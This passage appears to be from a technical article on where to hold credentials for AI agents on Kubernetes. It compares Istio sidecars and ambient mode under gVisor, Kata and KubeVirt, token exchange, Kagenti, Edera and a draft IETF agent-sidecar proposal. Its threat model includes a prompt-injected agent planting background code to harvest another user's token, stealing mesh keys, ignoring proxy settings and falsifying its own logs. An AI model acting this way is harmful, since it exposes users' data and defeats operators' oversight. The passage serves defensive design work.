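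That result fits the explanation above but doesn't prove that ambient mode fails for the same reason. The validator did detect the problem, and Istio has a similar check for sidecars that runs in the pod before the application starts. Ambient mode adds no container to the pod to run such a check, so an operator might not notice that the rules have no effect.

Sidecars may work in some gVisor clusters. Google's managed mesh normally gives new customers Google's own control plane, but it uses istiod if any cluster in the group runs GKE Sandbox, according to Google Cloud's *Supported features using Istio APIs (managed control plane)*. Google gives no reason for this exception. The exception suggests that Google expects some customers to use the mesh with GKE Sandbox, though the forum reply describes Google's support for gVisor as incomplete.

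gVisor has two options that might help. An operator can make it use the node's network stack, in which case the redirect rules should see the traffic, but this weakens the isolation that was the reason for using gVisor. The other option is experimental. gVisor's *Networking* describes a setting that sends the sandbox's packets over a Unix socket to a proxy outside it. If the proxy isn't running when the sandbox starts, gVisor refuses to create the sandbox, which is the safe way to fail. The proxy has to do any filtering, and traffic from additional network interfaces bypasses it.

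This second option is close to what a ztunnel for gVisor would need. But the ztunnel accepts TCP connections from a kernel and has no documented way to take raw IP packets from a socket, so someone would have to write code to turn those packets into TCP connections.

### Kata Containers and other virtual machines

Kata has a similar problem for a different reason. The network plugin gives the pod an `eth0` interface, and Kata adds a second interface for the virtual machine. Kata Containers' *Networking* explains that filters pass every packet arriving on one interface straight out through the other. These filters run before the node kernel's IP layer, so Istio's redirect rules in the pod's namespace probably never apply to the traffic.

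Cilium documented a related limitation in version 1.15. Its socket-level load balancer normally changes a connection's destination as the application opens the connection, but this can't work with Kata because the application opens its sockets in the virtual machine's kernel, which Cilium's programs on the node can't reach.

A sidecar avoids the problem by running inside the virtual machine with the application. Zhang deployed two sample applications with sidecars on Kata 3.0.2 and a development version of Istio 1.17 (*Inject Workloads with Kata Containers in Istio*, March 2023). Under Kata, the default setup container writes the redirect rules in the virtual machine's own kernel. Zhang listed Istio's network plugin as still to be verified. Ambient mode requires that plugin, so Zhang's result doesn't apply to it.

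An operator who uses Kata to protect the node from a hostile agent therefore has two imperfect options. The mesh design known to run on Kata puts the key in the same virtual machine as the agent. Ambient mode keeps the key outside that virtual machine, but may not be able to intercept the agent's traffic.

KubeVirt runs full virtual machines inside Kubernetes pods. Red Hat's *kubevirtInterfaces pod annotation doesn't work in OSSM 3.1* describes a setup in which the Istio sidecar shares a pod with the virtual machine but runs outside it. Code in the virtual machine would have to escape it before it could read the sidecar's memory. Whether the proxy shares a kernel with the agent matters more for protecting a key than whether they share a pod.

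Traffic sent by a KubeVirt virtual machine passes through the node kernel's IP layer, but it looks like incoming traffic because it arrives on a virtual interface. Istio 1.25 added the annotation `istio.io/reroute-virtual-interfaces`, which makes both sidecars and ambient mode treat this traffic as outgoing. It also covers Docker running inside a container, which coding agents may need to build software. Istio's *Resource Annotations* lists the annotation as alpha.

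It replaced an older annotation, which Red Hat found had stopped working. In a test with Istio 1.26.3, the redirect rule for the virtual machine's interface was missing, and the remaining rules would have delivered the machine's outgoing connections to the sidecar as incoming ones.

| Sandbox | With a sidecar | With ambient mode |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Linkerd failed in May 2026 with both ways of writing the rules. Google's managed mesh makes some provision for GKE Sandbox | Not on Istio's list of tested platforms; the documented network design suggests it would fail |
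| Kata Containers | Sample applications ran on Kata 3.0.2 with Istio 1.17-dev in 2023, without Istio's network plugin | Not on Istio's list; the documented network design suggests it would fail |
| KubeVirt | Works through an annotation, but the older form broke in Istio 1.25 | Istio lists it as supported through the new annotation, in alpha |

Until someone publishes a test of ambient mode with gVisor or Kata, operators will have to run their own. They can enrol a sandboxed pod, have it call a service, and look for the connection in the ztunnel's log. They should also call the pod from outside the mesh and check that a policy meant to block the call does so. It is also sensible to require mTLS on every service that agents can reach, because a service that accepts plaintext may accept agent traffic that has bypassed the ztunnel.

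Ordinary containers can also miss redirection if they start before istio-cni is ready. According to Red Hat's *Race conditions in pod scheduling leading to mesh bypass*, this can happen when the cluster adds a node as well as after a restart. A platform that adds nodes for bursts of agent tasks will often face this risk, so turning on Istio's setting for preventing it is more important there than in the shop's usual cluster.

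### Which agent is calling, and for whom?

Suppose redirection works, and two agent-runner pods call the reports service. One is preparing a summary for Alice, who works in engineering and finance, and the other is working for Bob in human resources. Both connections carry the identity agent-runner, so a policy has to treat them alike. A policy could use Solo's per-pod claims to tell the pods apart, but a pod's name doesn't identify the person who gave it the task.

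Baran (2026) writes in *Istio authorization stops at identity, not at what a workload may do* that Istio's policies have "no view of the person whose request started the chain". They also can't express a rule such as "only the owner of this record may read it." Baran is writing for Cerbos, which sells software for making authorization decisions, but his description of Istio is accurate.

A common remedy is to send a second credential inside the request. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which mTLS identifies the service that is calling, and a signed token, a JWT, names the user and the agent. The process works like this:

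1. Alice logs in and receives a token from Keycloak, an open-source identity server.
2. She picks an agent called summarizer-tech, and her request goes to the service that runs the agents.
3. A proxy called AuthBridge intercepts the request and exchanges her token at Keycloak for a new one that names both Alice and summarizer-tech.
4. The agent service sends the new token with its request to the document service.
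5. The document service verifies Keycloak's signature and asks a policy engine whether this user and this agent may read the document.

The policy engine allows only what both of them may do, so an agent can narrow Alice's permissions but can't extend them. With the agents in the demonstration, Alice would get these results:

| Agent | Documents the agent may read | What it may read for Alice |
|---|---|---|
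| summarizer-tech | Finance and engineering | Finance and engineering |
| reviewer-ops | Engineering and admin | Engineering |
| summarizer-hr | Human resources | Nothing |

The example token reverses the subject and the actor, and needs correcting before anyone copies it. It has summarizer-tech as the subject and Alice in the `act` field. In RFC 8693, the standard for this exchange, the subject is the person being represented and `act` identifies whoever is acting for them. Software that follows the standard would treat Alice as acting for the summarizer.

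Until Alice's token expires, hostile code in the agent's own pod can read any document that both Alice and the agent may read. It doesn't need to forge or steal a token, because it already has Alice's and the mesh will authenticate its connections. Red Hat writes that a compromised service can't forge the token and that someone who steals it can't get past mTLS, which is true for a thief elsewhere in the cluster. Limiting hostile code to the documents Alice and the agent share is still a large improvement on an agent that can read everyone's documents.

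Keeping credentials outside the pod helps less if one agent pod serves many users. Instructions hidden in one of Alice's documents could make the agent leave code running in the background that collects Bob's token when his task arrives. Starting a new pod for each task and deleting it afterwards prevents this, as long as the pods don't share storage.

Giving each user or task its own SPIFFE certificate would also distinguish them. Red Hat decided against this for users because SPIRE suits long-running workloads that an operator registers at deployment, while users come and go. A ten-minute agent is more like a login session than the payments service, so the same reasoning favours putting the task's identity in a token.

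The service at the end of the chain still has to check the token. Baran cites guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, that calls for checks at every step and at the final tool or database. He estimates that with Istio's external authorization, a request that leads to three further internal calls needs five checks. Caching the results makes this faster, but if a proxy caches a user's role for sixty seconds, the user can keep using that role for up to sixty seconds after an administrator removes it. In the arrangement Baran describes, Envoy requests these checks, so in ambient mode they would need a waypoint.

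### Kagenti puts helpers back in the pod

Kagenti, Red Hat's experimental platform for running agents on Kubernetes, uses ambient mode, but the agent's pod still contains credentials. Red Hat's *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* (2026) describes an engineer's two weeks of testing Kagenti with three agents: a coordinator, a worker and a critic. The ztunnel handled mTLS between them. The stated reason for choosing ambient mode was to save memory and processor time.

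Kagenti also added two helper containers to each agent's pod. One, spiffe-helper, gets a certificate from SPIRE and keeps it up to date. The other registers the agent with Keycloak so the agent can exchange tokens. The agent can then prove its identity with a short-lived certificate instead of a permanent API key. This is useful because, according to a finding Red Hat cites, 70% of leaked secrets still work two years later.

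However, the certificate's private key, which is separate from the ztunnel's key, is also in the pod, where hostile code can try to steal it. If only Keycloak accepts the certificate, a thief may be able to obtain tokens as that agent. If the mesh trusts the same SPIRE server, the stolen key could also serve as a mesh key, and the operator would lose the protection that ambient mode provides. Using separate certificate authorities for Keycloak and the mesh would avoid that.

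The mesh policies in the test let any agent in the namespace call any other, along with Kagenti's own components. A caller from an unauthorized namespace had its connection reset before it could send an HTTP request, so the ztunnel was enforcing the policies. But a hostile worker could still send anything to the critic that was supposed to check its work. The coordinator had its own service account, so if the other agents did too, narrower policies were possible.

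The engineer also lost the agents' activity records twice without any error message. In one case, the agents sent them to port 4318 while the collector was listening on 4317. A more basic problem is that a hostile agent can falsify or omit its own records. The ztunnel's log has much less detail, but code in the pod can't edit it.

Red Hat describes Kagenti as production-ready for single agents, but the version tested was v0.2.0-alpha.19, and the same article says the technology isn't part of a supported product.

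Three months later, Red Hat added AuthBridge, an Envoy sidecar. It spares developers from writing token-exchange code, but it puts the kind of proxy that ambient mode had removed back in the pod. Outside services such as GitHub, Slack and Amazon's storage service don't accept the demonstration's tokens, so Red Hat planned a separate credential gateway to translate them for these services, starting with Amazon's.

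### Edera isolates the agent but can give it the key

Edera sells a container platform that runs workloads in zones, which are virtual machines with their own kernels. Its approach to identity shows that strongly isolating a workload and keeping a key from it are separate decisions.

SPIRE's usual agent on the node can't inspect processes inside a zone, so Edera puts a SPIRE agent in every zone that needs identities, according to its *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE*. The SPIRE server uses Edera's software on the host, not the zone itself, to verify that the zone is genuine. The server can also require an exact version of the zone's kernel.

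A workload gets no identity by default. The operator can grant one in two ways:

- With `--enable-identity`, the workload finds a certificate and its private key as files in `/run/spire/identity`. The files are read-only, which prevents the workload from changing them but not from copying them.
- With `--enable-spire-access`, the workload can connect to the SPIRE agent and request certificates itself.

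Either option gives a hostile agent its own key. The zone still limits the damage to other workloads, because the agent would have to escape a virtual machine to reach their keys. Edera can also give each zone a distinct identity based on a random ID, so other services can tell apart two agents that run the same program. In standard ambient mode, those agents would share an identity and a key.

The operator can't yet combine these advantages with a ztunnel that holds the key outside the zone. Edera lists integration with Istio, Linkerd and Cilium as planned, and the SPIRE feature is in alpha and off by default.

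### A proposal for agent sidecars

*Agent Trust Enforcement for Autonomous AI Systems* (Sharif, 2026) proposes adding a sidecar to every agent pod, whereas ambient mode removes sidecars. The sidecar would have separate checks for calls to models, databases and other APIs. The proposal is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in August 2026, not an adopted standard.

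Each agent would have a trust level from 0 to 4. At level 0, an agent could run read-only database queries. Changing existing records would need level 2, and deleting them level 3. Level 4 operations, such as deleting a whole table, would need a person's approval. The agent would hold no passwords or API keys. The sidecar would fetch each credential from a secrets manager such as HashiCorp Vault, use it for one operation and discard it.

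Sharif argues that a mesh can't protect a database password stored in an agent's environment variables, because an attacker can trick the agent into including it in a reply. He is right, and this applies to ambient mode as much as to sidecars. Some of his other objections to meshes are out of date. For example, he writes that a mesh can't distinguish a request to a model from other HTTP requests, but a waypoint running agentgateway can.

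The proposal assumes an agent that makes mistakes or follows bad instructions more than one that runs hostile code. Several of its protections depend on the agent's cooperation or on the barrier between containers in one pod:

- The agent's traffic can reach the sidecar through the `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY` environment variables, which hostile code can ignore. Sharif also allows redirect rules, which are harder to avoid.
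- The sidecar needs a way to log in to Vault, and the draft provides for doing this through Kubernetes. All containers in a pod run under the same service account, so the operator has to make sure that the agent's container has no token that Vault would accept.
- Fetching a password for one operation shortens the time that it is in memory, but an attacker who controls the sidecar can wait for the next one or request it.

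The draft's defaults are also looser than its stated rule of refusing everything that no policy allows. If the policy file is missing, the sidecar still starts and gives the agent level 1. A model that isn't in the policy requires level 1 by default, so the sidecar would let the agent call it.

The system adds a sidecar to pods that show signs of running an agent. One of these signs is an environment variable such as `OPENAI_API_KEY`, which usually means that the agent already has the key it isn't supposed to hold. Anyone who can edit a pod's definition can opt it out of the sidecar with an annotation, unless the operator blocks that separately.

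### Four places for the credential holder

These designs differ mainly in what an attacker has to defeat to copy a secret. The table assumes that the agent's traffic can't bypass the proxy and that the agent runs in an ordinary container unless a virtual machine is listed.

| Credential holder's location | Can the agent's code steal the secret? | Can it misuse the secret? | What else is lost if an attacker takes over the holder? |
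|---|---|---|---|
| Same pod: Istio's sidecar, Kagenti's helpers or Sharif's sidecar | Assume that it can. It is harder if only the agent is in a virtual machine, as with KubeVirt | Yes, and a stolen copy may work after the pod is gone | Usually nothing beyond that pod's own secrets |
| Same node, outside the pod: the ztunnel | Only by exploiting the ztunnel or escaping to the node | Yes, for any connection that policies allow, while the pod runs | The mesh keys of all enrolled service accounts on the node |
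| Separate pod: a waypoint that Kubernetes may put on any node | Only by exploiting the waypoint, or by escaping to the node if both are on the same one | Yes, but the waypoint can limit it to certain paths, tools or amounts | The API credentials of every workload that the waypoint serves |
| Separate machine: a waypoint on a node without agents, or a remote key server like Canal's | Only by exploiting the waypoint or key server over the network | Yes, within the same kinds of limits for a waypoint; a key server only performs handshakes | The credentials of every workload it serves, or of every customer in Canal's case |

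Each step that moves credentials further from the agent makes them harder to steal, but only rules limiting what the credential holder will do for the agent reduce misuse. Those rules depend on whether the proxy can read the request and identify the user or task behind it. A waypoint can identify the user only if the request carries a token.

The shared loss also tends to grow with distance, because operators rarely run a separate proxy machine for each agent.
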